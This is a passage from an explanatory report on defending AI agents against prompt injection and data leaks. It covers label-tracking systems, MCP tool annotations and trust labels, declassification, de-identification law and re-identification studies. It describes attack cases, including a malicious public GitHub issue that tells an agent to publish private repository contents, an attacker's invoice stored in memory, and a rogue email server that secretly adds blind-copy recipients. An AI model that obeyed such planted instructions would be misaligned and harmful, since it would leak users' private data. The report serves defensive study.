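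Microsoft acknowledges that Agent Framework has this problem. Once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report. The company is considering labeling messages individually and relaxing labels when the client condenses an old conversation. Relaxing them would need care, because a summary written by a model that read the bug report still depends on that report.

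Starting a new session would clear the label, but an agent with a memory can carry untrusted data into the new session. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday and is asked by the user to pay the invoice on Tuesday. If the client had saved the account number without its label, nothing would mark it as untrusted.

### Hiding less data and planning around labels

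Variables reduce label creep more effectively when each field has its own label. A mail system can often confirm when an email arrived, but not that its subject or body is trustworthy. With separate labels, the client can show the model the time and hide the rest.

In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid each transaction's untrusted description but passed the amount and date to the model. The model flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed because the model had received only trusted fields. But if outsiders can make payments to the user, they can choose the amounts, so the clinic would have to consider who controls each field before marking it as trusted.

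A model that isn't given the rules may open a variable unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model its current label and each tool's policy. The model must also give a reason for opening a variable and list the tools it plans to use afterwards. Without human approval, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. When people could approve blocked calls, it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

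Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of label checks. Those tests let an undefended agent act freely, but in real use such an agent often needs a person's approval before each consequential action. Even basic label checks reduced the number of these approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Researchers are also trying to determine which inputs influenced an output. One method identifies the messages that seem to matter and has the model rewrite its response using only those. If the assistant can confirm an appointment just as well without the two patients' letters in its context, the confirmation doesn't need the letters' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information passes from each input to the output, or studying the model's internal workings, but describes the general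 problem as unsolved.

### Planning before reading

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, avoids label creep in the planning model by having it write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step:

- retrieve a stored result
- call a tool
- question a second model
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
- repeat steps for each item in a list

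A checker calculates the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule, so the agent can't send half of a set of emails before the rest are blocked. SPA also keeps labels on stored results between requests. If the user returns a day after an invoice was stored, the planning model receives a description of the invoice but not its contents.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version, which splits each task into two to five successive requests. These are the results with and without label checks, with the completion rates measured when there was no attack:

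| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On the original benchmark, the checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 attempts, and the completion rate fell by 24 percentage points. Planning first may have stopped most of the other attacks, or the model may have resisted them on its own. A run of the same model without SPA would have separated these explanations, but Girrens and Wang don't report one. On AgentDojo-MQ, the benchmark counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

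The checks may be more useful against attacks these benchmarks barely test, such as the stored invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed harm.

SPA rejected about 53% of plans on AgentDojo when the checks were on, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for each argument separately. A payment tool could then require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted description of the purchase.

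### Recovering from a blocked call

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to help an agent continue after the policy engine blocks a call. APPA lists the options the rules permit. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that one call, or run an approved program that removes names. It can also read the problematic data in a separate branch of the conversation.

An agent that needs a few facts from an untrusted web page before it updates a company database can start a branch with a copy of the conversation and its label. The branch inherits the label because the agent could otherwise use the branch to remove restrictions from data it had already read. When the branch reads the page, its label becomes stricter, but the main agent's label stays the same. The branch can then return values in a form that the main agent fixed in advance, such as a ticket number and a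 severity from a short list.

If the organisation's rules allow the main agent to accept these values as trusted, the agent's label doesn't change. A malicious page can still make the branch choose the wrong severity. Abandoning a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Before allowing a call, APPA also calculates the label that the call would produce. Some tools read and send data in a single call, such as one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. If the policy engine checked only the conversation's label before the call, it would allow the email because that label would not yet reflect the ledger's confidentiality.

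Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on the 24 tasks of AgentThreatBench and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they designed. The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share of runs in which an attack succeeded. For Bench-Corp, the unprotected agent is APPA with an open policy.

| Model | AgentThreatBench, unprotected | AgentThreatBench, APPA | Bench-Corp, unprotected | Bench-Corp, APPA |
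|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% / 14% | 69% / 0% | 90% / 31% | 87% / 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% / 13% | 64% / 0% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92% / 12% | 76% / 0% | 93% / 30% | 89% / 0% |

The researchers repeated the tests with an extra prompt that encouraged the models to follow planted instructions. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA across both sets of tests. Those runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they provide much weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would. APPA reduced task completion by 14 to 23 percentage points on AgentThreatBench but had little effect on Bench-Corp, which the team built to test APPA's own features.

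APPA's recovery features let the agent complete many more tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks across both kinds of prompt. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35% when a blocked agent could not use the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case.

Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36–46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of runs. This isn't a fair test of what FIDES can do, because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for it omitted several of the benchmark's requirements, such as the exact recipients of some messages. But the results show that an organisation with label tracking can still be poorly protected if its policies are incomplete.

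### Trusted parts and remaining leaks

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that, for a fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data doesn't change anything an outsider can observe. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps.

Suppose the clinic has stored two public leaflets in variables, one on living with HIV and one on preventing it. The assistant reads a patient's test result and sends one of the leaflets to a printing company with her name on the order. The permitted-flow rule allows the leaflet through because its label is public, but the company can infer the test result from the choice of leaflet.

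A stricter property called non-interference would prevent this. Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. SPA covers some of these cases by giving every step in a branch the label of the condition that led to that branch. If the choice of leaflet depended on the test result, the leaflet order would be as confidential as the result. None of the three systems prevents leaks through timing.

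FIDES's guarantees also assume that tools do only what they are called to do. The postmark-mcp impostor received correct arguments and then added a blind-copy recipient to each email. FIDES would have checked the arguments, found nothing wrong and allowed the call. SPA can run a tool in a container without network access, but an email tool needs that access.

The labels have to be right, including the defaults. In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft described Agent Framework as treating unlabelled tools as trusted and public, but in its documentation it describes them as untrusted and public. If the announcement is right for the version a clinic has installed, a web search tool that someone forgot to label could bring in an attacker's text without triggering any restrictions on the agent. The clinic should test which default its version uses before relying on either statement.

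Labels also don't make information accurate. Costa and colleagues excluded attacks from their count of successes if they changed only the wording of a result and not the agent's actions. In the clinic, such an attack could put the wrong dose into a patient's letter. FIDES can also require the letter's text to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't use anything from the web in any letter it sent.

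## How tools and clients exchange labels

FIDES and similar systems can only track labels if each tool's results have a label. The clinic can label records from its own database. For a tool on another company's server, either that company has to supply the label or someone at the clinic has to work out what the tool returns.

An MCP server gives the client a list of tools, and for each tool it can include annotations, which are optional statements about how the tool behaves.

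### Four hints about a tool's behaviour

Since March 2025, MCP has had four behavioural annotations, called hints. Each is true or false, with a default that applies when a server omits it.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation step |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning |
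| idempotentHint | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server sends no hints about a tool, the client should assume by default that the tool could delete data and contact outsiders. Many servers send none, and *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) quotes a draft in which MCP contributors acknowledge that many clients don't apply these defaults. Clients also use the hints differently. Copilot in the code editor VS Code asks for confirmation before it runs any tool not marked read-only, while Claude Code uses the same hint to decide which tools can run at the same time. A tool falsely marked read-only would run without confirmation in Copilot and could cause conflicting changes in Claude Code.

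None of the hints describes how sensitive a tool's results are. The clinic's tool for reading opening hours and its tool for reading patient records would have identical hints, because both only read data and neither contacts outsiders. Dumbris points out that the hint about outside parties also combines the risk of reading text that outsiders wrote with the risk of sending data to them.

A tool's definition can change who sees its arguments. Since July 2026, a server can have the client copy an argument into the header of a web request, so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises developers not to do this with passwords or personal data, because intermediaries can read the headers. The clinic's client should refuse any tool definition that would put a patient's name in a header.

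### What an unverifiable hint is worth

When developers reviewed the original proposal for annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

Under the Model Context Protocol, every annotation is a hint, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust. The protocol's maintainers say that in practice, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install. A clinic with trust tiers has a better basis for deciding which servers to trust.

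The maintainers now distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from elsewhere, such as the authorisation system or the environment in which the tool runs. For example, a server's claim that it never contacts outsiders is a hint, and a network rule that blocks its outgoing connections would be the contract that enforces it.

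The harm from a wrong sensitivity label depends on how the client uses it. If a server wrongly marks data as private and the client becomes stricter, the clinic has to handle an unnecessary approval, whereas a client that releases data wrongly marked as public can expose a patient's information. The clinic can therefore accept labels that add restrictions from almost any server, but should accept labels that remove them only from servers it has good reason to trust.

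### The proposal for trust and sensitivity labels

Developers change MCP through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let servers label the data that a tool returns. Morrow's summary of it appears in the discussion of a related proposal, SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, and lists five fields for results:

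- sensitiveHint, which the developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, describes as low, medium or high
- privateHint, for private data
- openWorldHint, for data from outside sources
- maliciousActivityHint, for signs of an attack
- attribution, for where the data came from

A server could label each item in a list of search results separately. Clients would also send labels with their requests, so that servers could take the labels into account.

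As Dumbris describes the rules for combining labels, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. A true-or-false field stays true once any piece of data has set it, and the list of sources grows. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads a patient's record and then a page about her drug:

| Data | Sensitivity | Private | Open world | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | High | Yes | No | Records system |
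| Drug page | Low | No | Yes | Drug website |
| Session after both | High | Yes | Yes | Both |

The last row is the join of the first two. A client could then refuse to send anything from this session to an open-world tool. Joining labels this way also causes label creep.

The five fields don't include legal categories or permitted regions, so a server couldn't mark a letter as health data that has to stay in the EU. Each server's developer also decides what "high" means. A payroll company might use it for salaries and a hospital supplier only for HIV results, so the clinic would have to translate each server's levels into its own classes.

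Labels on requests can disclose information. A search for two drug names reveals little about who is asking, but labeling it "high" and "private" suggests that a real patient takes both drugs. A clinic should remove such labels before calling a service that isn't cleared for patient data.

The client also has to remember the session's label. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer assume that two calls on one connection belong together. The revision added no new hints.

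SEP-1913 has not become part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft in April 2026, meaning it had a sponsor and was under informal review. In late November, it was still not in MCP's index of accepted and final proposals.

Trust labels probably won't be in the next release either. A Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap from 16 November schedules that release for 30 March 2027, with the review window closing in mid-January, and doesn't list trust labels among its priorities. An older proposal needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers, and a place in the review queue, before it gets its next formal review.

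None of the Model Context Protocol's official extensions covers trust labels so far, but companies can publish their own extensions in the meantime. *MCP Extensions* lets any developer use a domain name they own as an extension's prefix. An official extension can become stable only after two independent implementations, one in a client and one in a server, have worked together.

### Labels from GitHub's server

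Microsoft and GitHub built a prototype in 2026 that needs no change to MCP. It puts labels in _meta, an existing MCP field for extra information, so clients that don't recognise the labels can ignore them. Each label covers both integrity and confidentiality, and can apply to a whole result or one part of it. Parts without their own label inherit one.

GitHub's MCP server can now label files and issues by the repository they come from:

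| Source | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| Private repository | Private | Trusted |

If an agent has read a public issue and a private file, its context is both untrusted and private, and a policy can stop it from posting in public. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption.

Like other labels based on location, these fail when a text's location doesn't reflect who wrote it. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, GitHub's server will label it trusted, along with any instruction an attacker hid in it. The server will label a public repository's documentation untrusted even if only employees can edit it.

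The labelling is optional and has to be turned on in the server's configuration. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that keeps a running label and attaches it to each tool call. According to Microsoft, the agent enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server and doesn't yet support other servers.

### A labelled message and its policy

In Microsoft's design, a server can also attach a policy to each tool. The prototype's policies are in Rego, a language for writing access rules. The policy engine checks a proposed call and its labels against the policy to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. A policy can use the server's read-only tools to look up facts.

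Microsoft gives the example of an agent that wants to post a message in a Teams channel saying that a new model will be announced on Friday. The call as a whole has the label "untrusted, public", which means that something untrusted may have influenced the agent. The text of the message has its own label, which marks it as trusted and names two people who may read it. The policy engine then works through these steps:

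1. It checks whether the call as a whole is trusted. If so, it allows the message. Here the call is untrusted, so it continues.
2. It looks up the channel's members and removes the two permitted readers from the list.
3. If nobody is left, it allows the message.
4. If anyone is left, it asks the user for approval and identifies the people who would newly see the text.
5. If it can't complete the checks, it denies the call.

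If the channel has five members, including both permitted readers, the user has to decide whether the other three may see the announcement.

The first step is too lenient for a clinic. It stops an attacker from triggering a disclosure, but an assistant that had read only trusted records could still post a diagnosis to the wrong channel by mistake, because the policy engine would not check who was in the channel. The clinic should check the readers in every case.

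A policy supplied by the server is also only as reliable as the server. A dishonest server could send a policy that allows everything, or leave members out when the policy engine looks them up. The clinic can use the server's policy to add restrictions but should write its own minimum rules.

### Gateways for servers that send no labels

If a server sends no labels, the clinic could install a gateway, a program that sits between the client and its MCP servers and adds the labels. Microsoft has released an open-source one. For each tool, someone has to give the gateway a schema for the results, a short program that works out their label, and a policy. Postmark's genuine server has 24 tools, so it would need 24 of each, although built-in policies can save some of the work.

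Microsoft also suggests a simpler method based on the four hints. For example, a client could always allow a read-only tool that contacts no outsiders, allow one that does only if every argument is public, and ask for approval before using a destructive tool. The clinic would need another rule for its email tool, which contacts outsiders and isn't read-only, but adds a message instead of deleting anything.

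*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that uses labels on tools instead of on individual pieces of data. A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, each high or low: one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the places it writes to. SAMOS then tracks the level of the whole session.

Ntousakis tests SAMOS on an attack against GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository, and one issue contains an instruction to read the repository author's other repositories and publish what they contain about the author. Reading the issues marks the session as low. When the agent then tries to open a private repository, SAMOS blocks the call.

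This case study is the only evaluation. Ntousakis reports no figures for how many attacks SAMOS stops, how many ordinary tasks it blocks or how much it slows an agent down. The design looks plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for FIDES.

SAMOS blocks this attack earlier than GitHub's labels would, since those let the agent read the private file and stop only the public post, after the client has sent the file to the model's host. But SAMOS has no integrity label, so in this example it has to treat public data as suspect. Under the same policy, the clinic's assistant couldn't open a patient's record after checking the clinic's own opening hours.

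Labelling whole tools also fails when one tool returns different kinds of data. GitHub's tool for reading files can open both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests splitting such a tool in two, or changing it to return a label with each result. A policy that has to decide whether to allow the read can't use a label that arrives with the result.

Morrow's other proposal, SEP-1862, would address the timing by letting the client send the server the intended arguments before calling a tool and get back hints for that call. The server could then mark a call to a file tool as harmless if it only reads. But this request discloses the arguments to the server. If they include a patient's name, the client has to check whether the server may receive it before sending the request.

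A gateway can monitor only the calls that pass through it, so it would miss web searches that the model's host runs on its own servers and everything the client sends to the host. SAMOS also starts a new session whenever a client connects to a server, so under the July 2026 revision it would need another way to identify which calls belong to the same task.

### Servers that lie about their labels

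The main objection to all these designs is that a dishonest server can send false labels. gyorgy argues that a server that puts false information in its list of tools can just as easily put it in the fields that SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 would add. The two proposals would let honest servers describe themselves better but would not help a client detect a dishonest one.

The clinic can limit the damage by setting a minimum label for each server, based on its trust tier. The client then combines this minimum with whatever label the server sends:

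label used = label sent ⊔ minimum label for the server

Suppose the minimum for the search company is "untrusted, public", because anyone can write a web page. If the company labels a page as trusted, the result is:

(trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, public)

The false label has no effect. The company also can't get more data by claiming that its tools contact no outsiders, because the clinic sets the company's ceiling from contracts, audits and other evidence. The company could still mark harmless pages as private, which would block some of the assistant's later calls, but staff would probably notice.

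This protection limits what labels can achieve. If the clinic gave GitHub's server a minimum of "untrusted, private", every result would get that label regardless of GitHub's own labels. With a minimum of "untrusted, public", the client would ignore GitHub's "trusted" labels but still use its distinction between private and public repositories. The clinic would have no safeguard if GitHub labelled a private file as public. Labels therefore let a client treat data from a well-graded server more precisely, but they can't justify trusting a server that the clinic would otherwise distrust.

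The client also has to identify the server. Under the July revision, servers should include their name with each result, but the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers calls this information "self-reported and unverified" and rules out using it for security. The clinic should tie each minimum label and ceiling to a verified web address or a digest of the installed code. It should also include the hints in the digest of a server's tool list, so that a tool newly marked as read-only triggers a review.

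Even correct labels don't control what a server does with data it is allowed to receive. SAMOS addresses part of this by having developers declare which network addresses, files and programs a tool needs, so that administrators can block everything else. This would stop a calculator tool from contacting anyone, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent its blind copies through the email service it was supposed to use.

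Data can also leak when every server is honest. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that spread passwords and other credentials between servers by combining tools as a task requires. The operator of a server that holds a password has no reason to label the password public, and a client that kept the label could stop the agent from copying the password somewhere else.

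## Releasing data that the rule would block

The clinic's rule blocks three transfers that its assistant needs to make. The assistant can't search for two drug names, because the model took them from a patient's record. It can't confirm one patient's appointment after reading letters about two others. It also can't email the translated letter to the patient who is entitled to it, because her email provider has no grade.

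A scheme without exceptions can stop a lot of harmless work. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that held someone's private records and answered requests from outsiders. When they made the agent block every message to a recipient it did not already trust, and the records' owner ignored its requests for permission, it completed none of its 105 harmless tasks.

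Computer scientists call a deliberate exception to the rule "declassification." The clinic can change the data so that it reveals less, ask a person to approve the transfer, or have a second model judge whether the message reveals anything protected.

### Redaction, placeholders and summaries

Redaction deletes identifying details. Pseudonymisation replaces them with codes that the sender can later reverse, which suits an agent because the answer has to make sense when it comes back:

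1. A detector on the clinic's own computer finds the names, addresses and numbers in the letter.
2. The client replaces each one with a placeholder, such as PERSON_1, and saves the pairs in a table.
3. The translation company translates the letter with the placeholders in it.
4. The client finds the placeholders in the translation and puts the original details back.

The table stays at the clinic. The last step, restoring the original values, can fail because a language model may alter, drop or invent a placeholder. The system in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks, and leaves the rest unchanged. Leaving a stray PERSON_7 in a patient's letter is embarrassing but less harmful than inserting another patient's name, which would be a breach.

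Most existing detectors miss too many sensitive values for pseudonymisation to work on long documents. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five open tools on 1,000 synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries in each of two languages. Even the best tool left at least one complete name, number or other value visible in 58% of the British documents and 61% of the Russian ones. A British document contained about 26 such values. If misses were independent, a tool that found 96.7% of the values would still leave at least one visible in 58% of documents (1 − 0.967²⁶ ≈ 0.58).

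Beskorovainyi's own tool combines the two strongest detectors and left a complete value visible in 0.2–0.3% of documents. He developed it on earlier documents from the same generator, so it would probably do worse on real letters. In summaries and replies written by two language models, the tool correctly restored at least 99% of placeholders in English but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian, mainly because Russian surnames change form with grammatical case.

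A summary or paraphrase can remove identifying details that a detector has no category for. In *P2Skill* (2026), a local model replaces details with general descriptions such as "a university" before a cloud model sees the request, then puts the specifics back into the answer. When the local model was the small Llama 3.2 3B, some identifiers still reached the cloud model.

### De-identification under HIPAA

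HIPAA gives US clinics two ways to turn patient information into data that its privacy rules no longer cover. A company that receives only such data does not need to sign a business associate agreement.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to her relatives, employers and household members. They include names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. The clinic must also remove:

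- every part of a date except the year, if the date relates directly to the patient
- exact ages over 89, which it may replace with "90 or older"
- places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

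Under the Expert Determination method, a person with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". The expert has to consider other reasonably available information and document the analysis. This would be impractical for each new message an agent writes, but an expert could assess a fixed form of message, such as a search that contains two names from a list of medicines and nothing else.

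A clinic can use codes to re-identify patients later, as long as it does not derive the codes from information about them or disclose how to reverse them. A code like PERSON_1 would qualify, but a patient's initials would not. Replacing only the names is not enough for Safe Harbor, because a letter that still gives an appointment date fails.

HHS, the US health department, acknowledges that both methods leave a small risk of identification and can make the information less useful. For example, a letter about adjusting an epilepsy drug week by week would make little sense if its dates showed only the year.

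### EDPS v SRB and pseudonymised data in the EU

EU law has no equivalent list of identifiers to remove. In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice considered whether coded data is still personal data for the company that receives it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could trace back to them, as Datenschutz-Notizen explains, and then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

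Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the decision. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises its three main findings:

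- An opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that it relates to that person without further analysis.
- Coded data is not personal data for everyone in all cases, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.
- The SRB had to tell people about the transfer regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them, because this duty depends on what the SRB itself could do when it collected the data.

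The case was about a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms. The clinic should therefore tell patients about a recipient even if it gets only coded letters.

According to Inside Privacy, the question for the recipient is whether it can reasonably identify the person. The answer can change as technology improves, and language models with web search have made identification much easier.

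### How often models identify people in redacted text

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had written about their work on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. They removed direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of language models to name each person. The five best configurations, all with web search, named the right person in 47–48% of interviews. Three open-weight models without search did so in 15–28%, using what they had learned in training.

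The researchers then tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. Masking names and similar details with Presidio only reduced the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed just 0.42% of the text. The models relied on ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job alongside a project and its dates.

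Paraphrasing the masked text reduced the average to 45.9%, and replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%. Some models identified the resulting contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the rate to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it. The clinic could not rely on such an instruction anyway, because the recipient decides how to prompt its own model.

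Everyone in the study had a public profile that matched the interview, so these figures do not measure the risk for an average patient. They are more relevant to a patient who writes publicly about her rare disease. An attacker can also often tell which guesses to trust. For the six strongest configurations, 89–97% of the identifications the model marked as high-confidence were correct.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured privacy and usefulness on 53 real interviews that an earlier attack had linked to particular people. Their system, AURA, looks for details that could identify someone, masks them and writes less specific replacements. They compared it with several alternatives, including rewriting under differential privacy, which chooses words partly at random to put a mathematical limit on how much each can reveal. Lowering its setting,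 ε, increases the randomness.

The table gives the range across three attacking models. Usefulness is the share of facts about a person, paired with what that person said, that a judging model could still recover.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Rewriting with a short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewriting with a detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
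| An earlier anonymiser that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

No method kept nearly all the useful information while preventing most identifications. AURA is a good compromise, but the version in the table uses a model with web search to work out which details are identifying. If the clinic used it on a patient's letter, the searches could disclose what the clinic was trying to hide. A version that looks for eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, avoids this problem, but attackers identified 3–14 people from its output.

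### What redaction costs in task quality

Redaction barely affects performance when a task doesn't depend on the missing details. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The best model scored 0.86 on the original documents and 0.84–0.86 on redacted ones, even though an average document contained 86 names, dates and similar details. However, a classifier only has to choose a category, while the clinic's assistant often has to write an answer that fits a particular patient.

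Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended requests in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*. They took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had a separate model score the responses. When users asked the model to carry out a specific task, removing information about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points. Removing health information raised the score by 0.19 points, probably because health information was irrelevant to most of these tasks.

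False details can do more harm than missing ones. For these tasks, replacing health information with invented information scored 14.04 points worse than removing it. In conversations where users wanted personal support, replacement scored 1.64 points better. The points come from a scoring model and have no fixed meaning, but the first result is a clear reason for a clinic to be wary of replacement. If the client disguised a patient's drug as another real drug, the assistant could check the wrong interaction and return a confident answer.

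### Robust declassification

Some data, such as the letter to the patient, has to be sent unchanged, so the clinic needs a procedure for approving the transfer. An attacker could try to misuse this procedure by planting a false statement that the user has already agreed to share a file. Robust declassification prevents this by forbidding untrusted content from triggering a release.

Kolluri and colleagues achieve this by letting a sending tool run under either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule. For data d and recipients R, the condition is:

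context is trusted, or R ⊆ readers(d)

A release therefore requires a trusted context. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to email the letter, and the main model then reads a web page about the patient's drug. The context becomes untrusted, so the email needs approval. If the client had instead kept the page in a variable and had a second model read it, the context would have stayed trusted.

The clinic should require approval for a new recipient even in a trusted context, because the model can still get the address wrong. An attacker may also be able to trigger an approval prompt, and then the person reading it is the last safeguard.

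Kolluri and colleagues distinguish approving a call from endorsing data, which means marking untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This saves time, but a user who overlooks a malicious item in the list endorses that item too.

The researchers deliberately did not let users lower the confidentiality of data in the same way. Whether someone should receive private information usually depends on the situation, so they ask the user about each call. Likewise, the doctor should approve sending this letter to this patient rather than mark the letter as public.

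### Measuring how often an agent asks

Kolluri and colleagues propose two ways to measure how often an agent needs approval. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of calls that needed approval in the tasks an agent completed. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completed with at most k approvals per task.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them, with zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%.

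These are the results for 97 AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action.

| Agent | Approvals in completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the planner that knows the rules and the current label, needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, a newer model, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It also completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. Failed tasks don't count towards HITL load, so an agent could get a perfect score by failing every task that needed approval. But Prudentia completed only about two fewer tasks than FIDES, which is probably too few to explain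 most of the reduction in approvals.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a user would approve every necessary call in a completed task, so their figures measure how often an agent would interrupt the user, but not how well the user would decide.

### Approval fatigue and what a prompt must show

People who see too many prompts may start to approve them without thinking. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite studies from 2011 and 2016. Microsoft also warns that constant approvals make people less vigilant. Kolluri and most of these colleagues work at Microsoft, which is developing label checks as an alternative. Neither source measured fatigue among people supervising AI agents, but the concern is plausible. If an assistant asked a doctor for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 was harmful, she would see a harmful request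 about once every 25 working days.

A prompt that asks only "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the doctor no basis for a decision. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the data's labels and where it came from, and Microsoft recommends naming the people who would newly be able to see it. For the clinic, a useful prompt would show:

- the exact text and attachments, with any variables filled in
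- the recipient's full address and whether the clinic has used it before
- the class of the data and whose data it is
- who would newly be able to read it
- any untrusted source that the assistant has read
- the rule that blocked the transfer

The client should take these facts from the tool call and its labels. If the model wrote the explanation, an attacker who had influenced the model could also influence what the doctor read.

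The clinic should also limit what staff can approve. A doctor may let a patient receive a letter through an ungraded email provider, but the doctor's approval can't make it lawful to send the letter to a company that lacks a required contract. The policy engine should refuse that transfer without giving the doctor an option to approve it.

### A separate model as judge

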